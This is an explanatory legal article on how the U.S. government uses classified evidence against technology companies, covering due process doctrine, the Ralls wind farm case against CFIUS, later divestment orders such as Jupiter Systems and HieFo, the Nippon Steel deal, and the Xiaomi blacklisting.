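# Acting against technology firms on classified national-security evidence

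## How secret evidence enters a dispute between a government and a company

Governments can cite national security to block a foreign purchase, force an owner to sell, bar agencies from buying a supplier's goods, or order a product off the market. Usually the company learns why and can argue back. Sometimes it can't because the evidence is classified, meaning that the government has formally marked it secret and only cleared people with a need to know may see it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply-chain risk.

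These disputes raise the legal question of how much a court can check when one side has not seen the case against it. They also raise a question of legitimacy, which is whether the people bound by an official act accept it as rightful, even if they disagree with it. A government can win in court without gaining that acceptance.

### What classification is, and who may see the file

Presidents set almost all American classification rules. The basic text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which lets an authorized official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if it falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage a leak could reasonably cause. Information is Confidential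 if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

Because of the order's condition about government control, a software firm's own test results do not become classified just because they are alarming. But a government contractor that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

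To read classified material, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision from an agency (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An executive with a clearance can still lack a need to know, because defending one's company is not a government task. However, when a threat to life is imminent or the defence of the homeland requires it, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible, and the information stays classified. Officials who know of a dangerous flaw in a product can therefore sometimes tell the engineers who could fix it.

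Governments withhold this material because releasing it can cause specific kinds of harm. A remark from a private meeting narrows the source to the few people who were there. A transcript of a phone call reveals that somebody can listen to that line, and the target buys a new phone. Allies share intelligence on the understanding that it goes no further, and the order presumes that any unauthorised release of what they supplied causes damage. Some technical details, such as a working method of breaking into a network, are dangerous in anyone's hands. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official who listed ruined cyber exploits, damaged foreign relationships and deaths as consequences of careless disclosure.

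But officials also classify far too much. The order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition, and it tells them to leave information unclassified where there is significant doubt. That last rule, by its own terms, creates no right that a court could enforce. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Lauren Harper, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports that the last usable government-wide count dates from fiscal year 2017. Agencies then made 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, which carried existing markings into new documents. There were more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. A Secret marking therefore shows that an official once expected disclosure to cause harm, but not whether the underlying intelligence is correct.

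Agencies must mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified, so in principle they can give a company the unclassified portions without much extra work. Unclassified material is not always open to the public, however. CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) on a legislative proposal to let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that falls short of classification.

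### Three uses of secrecy

The best-known use of secrecy among lawyers is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a civil lawsuit. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces its modern form to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows sued. The Air Force refused to release the accident report, even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court held that the head of a department may claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that the claim succeeds if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. A judge must evaluate the claim but need not always read the document. In *Reynolds*, the justices relied mainly on the government's description of the report's contents.

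Years later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. She and other plaintiffs went back to court, alleging that the report contained nothing about secret equipment and that the Air Force had committed fraud. They lost because the appeals court found that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful. The history is still uncomfortable for the doctrine, which relies heavily on taking officials at their word.

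Once the state secrets privilege applies, neither side can use the evidence, and the suit may continue without it or end. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant claimed that the FBI had rejected him over his father's politics. The FBI replied that it had a lawful but secret reason. The judges reviewed the reason privately, agreed that it was both secret and a defence, and ended the case. Secrecy can also prevent the government from winning. In a 2011 dispute over a stealth aircraft contract, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief and left both where they had stood before suing.

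A government that relies on secret evidence to justify an order wants the judge to read it. It submits the material ex parte and in camera, meaning that only the government shows it to the judge, in private. Congress has written this procedure into many statutes. Elsea and Liu list, among others, the laws on economic sanctions, on excluding suppliers from federal purchasing, and on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for national-security risk. The secret pages are part of the administrative record, the set of documents an agency had before it when it decided. The company receives the record without those pages, while the judge reads all of it.

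A judge who reviews a secret report without the company present can notice that it is vague or fails to support the order, but not that it describes a factory the company sold two years earlier, because the people who know about the sale are not in the room. Britain and some other countries try to fill this gap with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who contest the secret evidence on the absent party's behalf. Even private review by a judge may not be guaranteed. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a surveillance statute with its own ex parte procedure had not displaced the state secrets privilege. Elsea and Liu think the same reasoning would probably apply to other statutes of this type, including the one on supply-chain exclusions. If so, the government could keep material from the judge as well.

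Some orders cite national security and give no reasons at all. Such an order may rest on damaging classified evidence, but it is equally consistent with thin intelligence, press clippings, a policy preference or a grudge. The courts have warned against assuming the worst in the case of individuals. Being refused a security clearance on unspecified grounds "in no way implies disloyalty", in a phrase from *Molerio* that the Supreme Court later adopted. A company's customers and lenders are still free to assume the worst about it.

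### How much process a company is owed

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process, which at its core means notice and a fair hearing. A test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much notice and what sort of hearing the government must give. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the facts of the case and the opinion. Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency told him by letter that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing but lost his benefits. He then sued, arguing that the government owed him an evidentiary hearing before it stopped paying.

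The Supreme Court disagreed, and said that courts should generally weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of adding safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

Tarn is a hypothetical company whose only product is software that schedules freight trains. At nine one evening, an agency orders it to shut the product down by morning, citing national security. Tarn doesn't know that the agency has intercepted a message in which a foreign intelligence officer boasts of having a man inside the company who can access its update server.

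Tarn's private interest is about as strong as a commercial interest gets. Its customers will move to a rival within days, and a victory in court next year won't bring them back. (Eldridge got into court partly on a similar point, that late repayment might not undo the damage to a sick man who depended on the money.)

The risk of error is also high, because spies boast, and the man may have left or the engineers may have replaced the server in the spring. Tarn could check all this in an afternoon, and the agency has no other good way to find out. Telling Tarn in a single sentence that somebody with access to the update server may be working for a foreign service would therefore do a great deal to prevent a mistake, and a full trial beforehand would add much less.

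On the government's side, the man might act tonight, and quoting the message would tell the officer that someone reads his mail. Even the one-sentence version might tip off the man if Tarn's managers handled it clumsily.

A court would probably let the shutdown stand overnight but require that Tarn get the substance of the allegation, and a chance to answer it, soon afterwards. *Mathews* requires some form of hearing before the government *finally* takes property, so the government may be able to act before a hearing in an emergency. If the agency had held the intercept for five months, the argument for acting overnight without warning would mostly fail. There are no numerical thresholds for these judgments, and two careful judges could reach different conclusions.

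The government won *Mathews*, and officials can cite it to justify providing less process. But according to the Social Security Administration's summary, one reason for the holding was that a claimant had "full access to the information and reasons" before losing benefits. Secret evidence removes that safeguard, so the result doesn't carry over to a company in Tarn's position, even if the test does.

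### Deference

A judge who reads the intercept still has to decide how far to trust the agency's view of it. Deference means giving weight to the government's judgment instead of deciding afresh, and in security cases courts usually start with the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. He lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance, citing past convictions, two of which he had not disclosed, and a history of drinking problems. The Court considered what it called the "narrow question" of whether a civil service appeals board could review the merits of the refusal.

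The Court held that it could not. A clearance is a prediction about what someone might do under pressure, and the justices thought an outside body without the expertise could not sensibly second-guess it. They added that the president's power to control secret information comes from the Constitution itself, and that courts have been reluctant to intrude in military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

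Those passages have been very useful to government lawyers. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, objected that the case was about what Congress had intended in a personnel statute, and that the remarks on presidential power misled the lower courts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), summarising Fisher's work, described how *Egan* came to signify "utmost" or even absolute deference. Fisher's reading seems better, and the facts support it. Egan knew the Navy's grounds and answered them in writing before the Navy decided. He was also asking the government to trust him with its secrets, which the Court thought obviously nobody has a right to, whereas a company selling software to railways makes no such request.

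The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) comes closer to a dispute over a business. Congress had made it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to designated foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to train members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. They also planned political advocacy for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka. They argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech, but the Court upheld it as applied to them by six votes to three.

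The majority gave the government no deference on the meaning of the First Amendment, warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", but it deferred heavily on the facts. It accepted the view of Congress, backed by an executive official's affidavit, that even benign help frees up a terrorist group's resources for violence. The government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" first, because such judgments often have to rest on incomplete information. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not made the strong showing needed to prosecute people for teaching and advocacy. The majority replied that demanding hard proof in this field would be dangerous.

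The warning against abdication has some force even if the government wins on nearly every disputed fact, because judges still decide what the Constitution requires, including how much notice a company gets. The plaintiffs in *Holder* could also read the government's affidavit and challenge it line by line, and the Court quoted from it in a published opinion. Deferring to evidence that the other side has read and failed to undermine is a smaller step than deferring to evidence it has never seen, and neither *Egan* nor *Holder* involved the larger step.

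### Who gives the order

A company's chances also depend on which part of the government acted. Congress can pass a law without giving anyone a hearing or stating its reasons. Courts review whether the law is constitutional, for instance whether it restricts speech too much or punishes a named company without trial. *Holder* also shows that judges give the government's view more weight when Congress and the executive agree.

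Presidents have no general duty to explain their decisions, though a particular statute may require them to make certain findings. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, does not cover the president. A company challenging a president's decision must instead argue that the president exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution.

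Agencies have the most difficulty relying on secret evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported, and it looks only at the record the agency had at the time, "neither more nor less". An agency risks losing in court if it gives no reasons, or if its real reasons are in a file that it won't produce.

How that would work with classified evidence is unsettled. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. According to Kaspersky's court filings, the department said that it had relied only on unclassified information, but also that it had reviewed classified information supporting the decision. Elsea and Liu consider what would have happened if the government had claimed the state secrets privilege over the classified part. The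 court would then have seen less of the evidence than the department had. It might have sent the decision back because it couldn't review a partial record, an outcome that would have favoured the company. Or it might have dismissed Kaspersky's suit, as in *Molerio*, because the privilege had deprived the government of a valid defence.

No court had to choose, because Congress had meanwhile banned Kaspersky software in the annual defence authorisation act. The appeals court in Washington upheld that law, then dismissed the challenge to the department's order because the law would still have banned the software even if the order were struck down.

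## CFIUS reviews and the Ralls wind farm case

Kaspersky's suit ended before any court had to decide how much of a partly classified file a company may see. Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind farm developer, had already won a ruling in 2014 that partly answered this question, in a case under the law that lets presidents block foreign takeovers.

That law is section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* traces it to 1987, when Fujitsu of Japan planned to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor from its French owner. The United States and Japan were in a trade war at the time. American chip companies and officials in Washington fought the deal, and Fujitsu withdrew, but the deal's opponents complained that the government had no legal power to stop such a purchase. Congress created that power in 1988. The president soon delegated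 the job of reviewing deals to CFIUS, which the Treasury Secretary chairs and whose members include the heads of the Defense, State, Commerce, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments.

### How a review works

Section 721, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers any merger or purchase that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The 2018 Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended it to some smaller investments, such as those in companies that hold sensitive personal data, and to some purchases of land near military sites.

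Most buyers can choose whether to notify CFIUS, but some must, including certain investors backed by foreign governments. The main reason to file voluntarily is that a clearance usually lasts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that the government generally can't reopen a deal that CFIUS has cleared in writing, whereas an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS also searches for unreported deals. A company that files learns very little at this stage. If the company agrees that the law covers its deal, CFIUS has ten business days to accept the notice or comment on it, and must explain what is missing if the notice is incomplete.

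The review then takes up to 45 days. Within the first 30 days, the Director of National Intelligence analyses any threat from the deal, gathers the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identifies gaps in what they have collected. The director sits on CFIUS without a vote and has no policy role there, which helps to keep the intelligence separate from the decision. CFIUS gets the analysis, and the intelligence committees of Congress get it once the case is over. The statute doesn't provide for the company to see it, so the company doesn't find out what the agencies believe about its owners or what gaps they acknowledge in their information.

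CFIUS must assess threat, vulnerability and consequences before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions or sends the case to the president. Its regulations define threat as the buyer's intent and ability to do harm, vulnerability as the ways the American business is exposed to that harm, and consequences as the damage to national security that could follow. *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, shows how this worked in a recent case involving Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-wall equipment with a Chinese owner. The threat came from the owner's ties to companies such as China Mobile, and from Chinese laws that compel firms to help the intelligence services. Jupiter was vulnerable because American defence and intelligence agencies used its products. The feared consequences were espionage and compromised computer systems.

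A company can usually say a lot about its vulnerability, because it knows its own products and customers, but much less about the threat if the evidence on that is classified. The classified evidence may matter less than it seems, though. Freshfields' lawyers tell clients that once CFIUS has found a serious vulnerability, it generally has little trouble making a threat argument against a Chinese investor.

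If the review leaves the risk unresolved, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 days, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It must tell the parties about any extension and the result. Many risky deals go ahead under a mitigation agreement, in which the buyer accepts conditions such as keeping its own staff away from sensitive data. CFIUS may agree to such conditions or impose them only if it concludes that they resolve the security concern. It must first consider whether they would work and whether officials could verify compliance.

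When no terms would satisfy CFIUS, the parties ordinarily abandon the deal, as Law360's *Blocking Ore. Wind Farms* (2012) noted. They do this quietly, and the statute forbids the government to publish what they filed. The public orders and lawsuits therefore involve a small and unusual group of buyers, so they make it hard to judge how fairly CFIUS treats everyone else.

Once a case reaches the president, a decision is due within 15 days. The president may block the deal only after finding that other laws, apart from a statute on economic emergencies, are inadequate and that there is "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". This is a low bar, because the evidence need only be credible and need only show that the buyer might do something that threatens harm. The president must announce the decision, but the statute doesn't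 require any reasons beyond the findings.

No court may review the president's decision or those findings. FIRRMA added rules for whatever lawsuits remain possible. A company challenging an action under section 721 must go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. If the court decides it needs classified or otherwise protected parts of the administrative record, the government submits them to the judges alone (ex parte and in camera), and the court keeps them sealed. FIRRMA also exempts these suits from the surveillance-law rules on how people can contest evidence from wiretaps and secret searches.

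A judge could therefore read the intelligence, find it weak, and still have to let the president's finding stand. The court can use the classified material only to decide other questions, such as whether CFIUS withheld something it could safely have disclosed.

### Four wind farms near a bombing range

Ralls was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese executives of the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer whose products include wind turbines. It looked for American sites where Sany could demonstrate its turbines to local buyers. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for four planned wind farms in north-central Oregon.

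Judge Karen Henderson (2014) wrote in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that three of the sites lay within seven miles of a restricted airspace and bombing zone maintained by the Navy, and the fourth lay inside it. Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, adds that the Navy trained drone pilots at the base. The Navy urged Ralls to move the fourth wind farm, and Ralls did, but the new site was still inside the restricted airspace.

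According to Ralls, the original developer already had nine other projects nearby, all with foreign-made turbines. Seven of those turbines were inside the restricted airspace, and one of the projects had foreign owners. The government's lawyers later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines operated near the airspace.

Ralls didn't notify CFIUS before it bought the companies. It submitted a 25-page notice on June 28, after CFIUS warned that the Defense Department would otherwise trigger a review. The notice explained why Ralls saw no danger in the purchase. Ralls then answered several questions and gave officials a presentation, but says nobody told it what the main concern was.

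On July 25 CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction, stay off the sites and remove its stored equipment within five days. A stricter order on August 2 prohibited Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations, and given CFIUS ten business days to object to the sale. Neither order identified the threat or the evidence for it.

Ralls sued on September 12. On September 28, President Obama issued his own order prohibiting the purchase and giving Ralls 90 days to sell. He also barred it from selling Sany products to anyone who would use them on those sites. This appeared to be only the second time a president had blocked a deal in this way since CFIUS was established in 1975. In the order, Obama cited the statutory formula about credible evidence but didn't say what Ralls might do from a wind farm. Spying on naval training is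 an obvious guess. When the appeals judges later asked what kind of evidence supported the decision, the government's lawyer said CFIUS and the president had relied on both classified and unclassified material.

The trial court dismissed most of the suit in February 2013. It held that Obama's order had replaced the CFIUS orders, so the claims against those orders were moot, and that the statute barred Ralls from arguing that the president had exceeded his powers or discriminated against it. In October the court dismissed the remaining due process claim. It held that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property because it had bought the companies knowing that a president might undo the purchase and had passed up the chance to seek CFIUS review first. Even if Ralls had protected property, the court thought it had received enough process by filing a notice and meeting officials.

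### Why the appeals court reversed

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed that decision on July 15, 2014. They first had to explain why they could hear the case, because under section 721 the president's actions "shall not be subject to judicial review".

Courts assume that Congress does not mean to bar constitutional claims unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it does. Henderson found none here. The bar covers the president's action "to suspend or prohibit" a deal, which she read as the final decision and not the procedure leading up to it. She relied partly on *Ralpho v. Bell*, a 1977 case about compensation for Micronesians injured in the Second World War. A claimant objected that the compensation commission had used secret evidence, and the D.C. Circuit heard his claim even though the statute called the commission's decisions "final and conclusive". The government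 argued that under section 721 Congress had meant to supervise the president itself. But Congress only received an annual report after the fact, and the judges didn't believe Congress had meant that report to replace the courts' usual role in policing procedure.

The government also argued that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The judges agreed that whether Ralls threatened national security was such a question, but concluded that they could decide whether Ralls should have been allowed to see the evidence.

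The judges then found that Ralls fully owned the four companies and their contracts under Oregon law from the day the purchase closed, and that the possibility of federal intervention did not make that ownership provisional. Otherwise, as Ralls's lawyers had put it, the government could avoid due process just by "announcing that future deprivations of property may be forthcoming". The judges contrasted Ralls's position with that of a company in a 1981 Supreme Court case, whose claim on Iranian assets depended on a licence that the president could revoke at any time. They also rejected the idea that Ralls had given up its rights by filing late, because the regulations allowed a buyer to file before or after closing.

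This part of the opinion is convincing. Landowners know that the state may someday take their land for a road, but they don't lose their right to a hearing because they know it.

Henderson quoted the *Mathews* balancing test to decide what sort of hearing Ralls should have had, but didn't work through its factors. She relied instead on the court's earlier cases about terrorist listings. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (NCRI, 2001), the Secretary of State had designated an Iranian opposition group as a foreign terrorist organisation, which cut it off from its American bank accounts. The statute gave the group no notice and no chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution required both, along with access to the unclassified evidence, even though the property at stake was a "small bank account". The judges admitted they had no reason to think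 the group could have changed the Secretary's mind, but they weren't willing to assume it couldn't.

The State Department argued similarly in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (PMOI, 2010) that nothing the group might have said would have made a difference. The court rejected this too, holding that the department had to show the group the unclassified material and let it respond before renewing the designation.

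Henderson thought these cases were "precisely on point". If an alleged terrorist group can see the unclassified file to defend a small bank account, it would be odd to deny the same to a company with about $6 million at stake. Due process therefore required, at a minimum, that the government do three things before the president prohibited the deal:

1. inform Ralls of the official action;
2. give it access to the unclassified evidence on which the government relied;
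3. let it rebut that evidence.

CFIUS could do all of this on the president's behalf. Ralls's presentation and answers to questions did not count as a rebuttal, because the company had to guess at the concerns it was arguing against.

### What Ralls did not win

The opinion also says that due process "does not require disclosure of classified information supporting official action". This makes the rule easy to apply, since every page either carries a classification marking or doesn't. But it fits badly with the purpose of a hearing, which is to catch mistakes. Suppose that CFIUS has a thick file of press cuttings and company records, and one intercepted phone call that actually persuaded it. It can satisfy *Ralls* by handing over the cuttings. If the analysts misidentified the caller, the company will probably never find out. (The federal appeals court for the western states has asked for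 somewhat more, in a case about an Islamic charity called Al Haramain.)

Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review*, a law firm's note to clients on the Ralls ruling, predicted that the practical effects would be limited because much, perhaps most, of the evidence in these cases was likely to be classified. Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Holds that CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* pointed out that Ralls might win in court and still never build its wind farms, because the president did not have to disclose "his thinking on sensitive questions". The judges themselves said they weren't sure more process would have led to a different decision. Even if a company refuted all the evidence it received, the president could still block the deal, and no court would review the finding.

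It is also unclear whether *Ralls* protects a buyer who files before closing, as the government prefers. Such a buyer doesn't yet own the business, and the judges stressed that Ralls's rights had vested "upon the completion of the transaction". Hunton thought the court would reject such a narrow reading, citing the court's footnote that nothing indicated Ralls would have received better process if it had filed early. But that footnote is about whether Ralls had waived its rights and doesn't address whether an early filer has any property to protect.

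The early filer's better argument is that a signed merger agreement is a valid contract, which the opinion also treats as property. But many large agreements take effect only if CFIUS approves, which makes them look more like the revocable Iranian licence. Mayer Brown concluded in an article on Mondaq that the court had left the question open, and thought that buyers might respond by reaching binding terms before they filed. The result is a little perverse, because a buyer has the clearest constitutional rights after closing the deal without first notifying CFIUS.

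### The documents and the settlement

The D.C. Circuit left Obama's order in place and sent the case back to the trial court. According to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the trial judge required CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified information and factual findings behind its recommendation. Ralls could then reply in writing, and CFIUS would send the president an updated recommendation. Law360's running list of reports on the case, *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, notes that Obama's order stayed in force in the meantime.

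On November 21, 2014, CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages under a court order. Officials had argued for two years that they owed Ralls none of this material, but they claimed executive privilege, which protects certain confidential communications inside the executive branch, over parts of only two documents. Mayer Brown's lawyers were surprised that the claim was so limited. The page count is a poor guide to the importance of the released material, because the most important evidence may have been in the classified part.

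The two sides settled, so the new recommendation never led to a public test of the evidence. Welitzkin (2015), in *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*, reported that they agreed to drop the litigation on November 4, 2015. They did not publish the terms. Ralls still had to give up the wind farms, but according to fDi Intelligence it could choose the buyer, reportedly an Atlanta physician. The same report noted that CFIUS had already approved Ralls's purchases of wind farms in Colorado and Texas, which suggests that the government objected to something about the Oregon sites, not to Ralls owning wind farms in general. That doesn't explain why other foreign-owned turbines near the same airspace were acceptable.

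The government settled even though no judge had shown any interest in questioning its view of the danger. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that it wanted to protect CFIUS's claimed power to issue orders on its own authority, as it had in July and August. Many lawyers who practised before CFIUS doubted that it had this power. The D.C. Circuit had revived Ralls's claims against those orders, reasoning that such orders never last more than 90 days and so would always expire before the courts could finish reviewing them. If CFIUS had lost on that point, it would have been weaker in every later negotiation because it could no longer have imposed its terms.

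Steptoe's account is a plausible guess about motives. FIRRMA has since removed much of the doubt about CFIUS's authority by expressly allowing it to suspend a pending deal during a review and to impose interim conditions on a completed one.

### A test of the Ralls rule in 2026

After *Ralls*, CFIUS began sending companies "due process letters", which set out its security concerns and as much of the unclassified information behind them as possible. For more than a decade, no court ruled on whether these letters were good enough. TikTok's owner sued over a presidential order in 2020, but the court put that case on hold. The first ruling came in the case of Jupiter, the video-wall company.

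Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without telling CFIUS, which asked for a notice in 2024. CFIUS concluded that a firm on an American list of Chinese military companies indirectly held a stake in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025), another Wiley note, adds that Suirui had to destroy or transfer any Jupiter source code and intellectual property it held. CFIUS extended the deadline, but Suirui missed it. In February 2026 the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721.

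In their defence, Suirui and Jupiter argued that *Ralls* entitled them to the unclassified evidence itself, but CFIUS's letters had only summarised it. The Justice Department replied that the trial court couldn't consider this argument, because FIRRMA sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. On May 26, 2026, the judge disagreed with the department, holding that nothing in section 721 stops a company from raising a constitutional defence when the government sues it. The ruling matters because a company would otherwise be unable to argue due process in the case that took its business away.

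The judge then rejected the defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge found that CFIUS's correspondence had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had been able to respond. The court put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court.

Freshfields calls this ruling a significant win for CFIUS and describes *Ralls* as requiring "an unclassified summary of the record". The *Ralls* opinion actually requires access to the unclassified evidence, and Ralls eventually received thousands of pages of it. A summary makes most sense as a substitute for documents that the government has to hide. If courts also accept summaries of unclassified documents, companies will have to trust officials to describe fairly documents that they could have handed over. A thorough letter might still serve a company just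 as well, and the judge decided only that the government was *likely* to win on this point. The companies appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was pending in early July 2026.

The ruling was less deferential on urgency. To get a receiver appointed before trial, the government had to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the judge held that the president's unreviewable finding was not enough to prove this. Officials had to offer evidence of the danger, which they rarely have to do under section 721. They did not have to show that Suirui had misused Jupiter, because the court accepted that the risk came from what Suirui's control of the company made possible. The companies argued that a threat the government had left alone for years could hardly be urgent. The judge answered that officials had pursued a sale in an orderly way and had sued promptly once the final deadline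 passed.

Jupiter may not survive until the case ends. In June the receiver reported that the company would run out of cash by mid-July, with both the appeal and the main lawsuit still undecided.

### Reasons and politics

Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Unwinding of 2020 Acquisition of U.S. Audio-Visual Technology Company* (2025) observed that the Suirui order cited only "credible evidence". Much of what the public knows about the reasons for the order came out later, because the government had to go to court.

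Trump's next divestiture order, on January 2, 2026, came with a better explanation. It concerned HieFo, a California company that had bought a chip business from Emcore, another American firm. According to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026), the order said that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo, and gave the company until July 1 to sell the business. The chips are optical components made of indium phosphide. Hogan Lovells' *US forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer of assets* lists artificial intelligence and telecommunications among the markets HieFo supplied.

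The order used the usual wording, but the Treasury published a statement the same day. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026), officials worried about access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, and about the possible diversion of its chips away from the United States. They also said that HieFo had never filed with CFIUS, and that the CFIUS team for unreported deals had found the purchase.

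HieFo, its customers and the public can learn from that statement what kind of danger the government had in mind, although it doesn't prove the danger was real. It reveals nothing obvious about sources. A company that hears of such concerns early enough can respond to them, perhaps by offering to guarantee supplies to American customers. The Ralls order could probably have included two similar sentences, unless the nature of the concern was itself secret.

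The Nippon Steel case shows that published reasons can leave questions unanswered. In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. In March 2024, with an election coming and the CFIUS review unfinished, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should remain in American hands. In December 2024 CFIUS told him its members could not agree whether the risks were manageable. He blocked the deal on January 3, 2025, using the same "credible evidence" wording.

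Biden said the country needed a domestically owned steel industry for its security and supply chains. Section 721 lets a president consider domestic production for defence needs, the capacity of domestic industry, and any other factor the president thinks appropriate. Economic nationalism and national security overlap so much in the statute that a president could act mainly on the former without misstating the law. Biden did not say in his order whether classified evidence played any part.

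Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued in the D.C. Circuit three days later. Since they could not ask the judges to review Biden's finding, they challenged the procedure. They claimed that the review was a sham because Biden had decided to block the deal for electoral reasons long before CFIUS finished its work. This would have extended *Ralls*, which concerned a company's complaint that it couldn't see the case against it, to cover a complaint that the companies' answers were ignored. A chance to rebut the evidence does little good if the decision-maker has already made up his mind. However, the deal had not closed, so the companies might have failed to show a vested property interest, and courts are reluctant to investigate a president's motives.

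Trump had also opposed the sale as a candidate. In April 2025 he ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement included a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over certain decisions, such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters. It may have removed the danger Biden saw, or neither president's decision may have had much to do with danger. Outsiders have no good way to tell, because CFIUS's analysis is confidential and no court can review the findings. The companies completed the merger that month, and the D.C. Circuit never ruled on whether a review with a predetermined outcome can satisfy due process.

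## Blacklists and licence bans against Chinese technology companies

Ralls could challenge the procedure behind the president's order, but not the findings. Companies have broader grounds for a challenge when the decision comes from a government agency, because a judge can then review whether the administrative record supports it. Several Chinese technology companies have sued to obtain that review.

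Most of these suits concern the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". Congress first ordered such a list in 1998, in section 1237 of a defence authorisation act, but the department didn't publish one until June 2020. That November, President Trump forbade Americans to invest in the listed companies. Two of those companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, sued early the next year.

### An award and a spending plan

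The department listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on January 14, 2021. It explained the decision only after Xiaomi sued, in a two-page memo that cited two facts from the company's annual report. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from a ministry that helps manage "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian companies support its armed forces. The company was also investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the department considered essential to modern military operations.

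In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing three days before the investment ban was due to start. Xiaomi had shown that more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce brand. Its competitors were also putting 5G and AI into their phones. Judge Rudolph Contreras reasoned that if working on technology with military uses were enough, the department could list any Chinese company that did so, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

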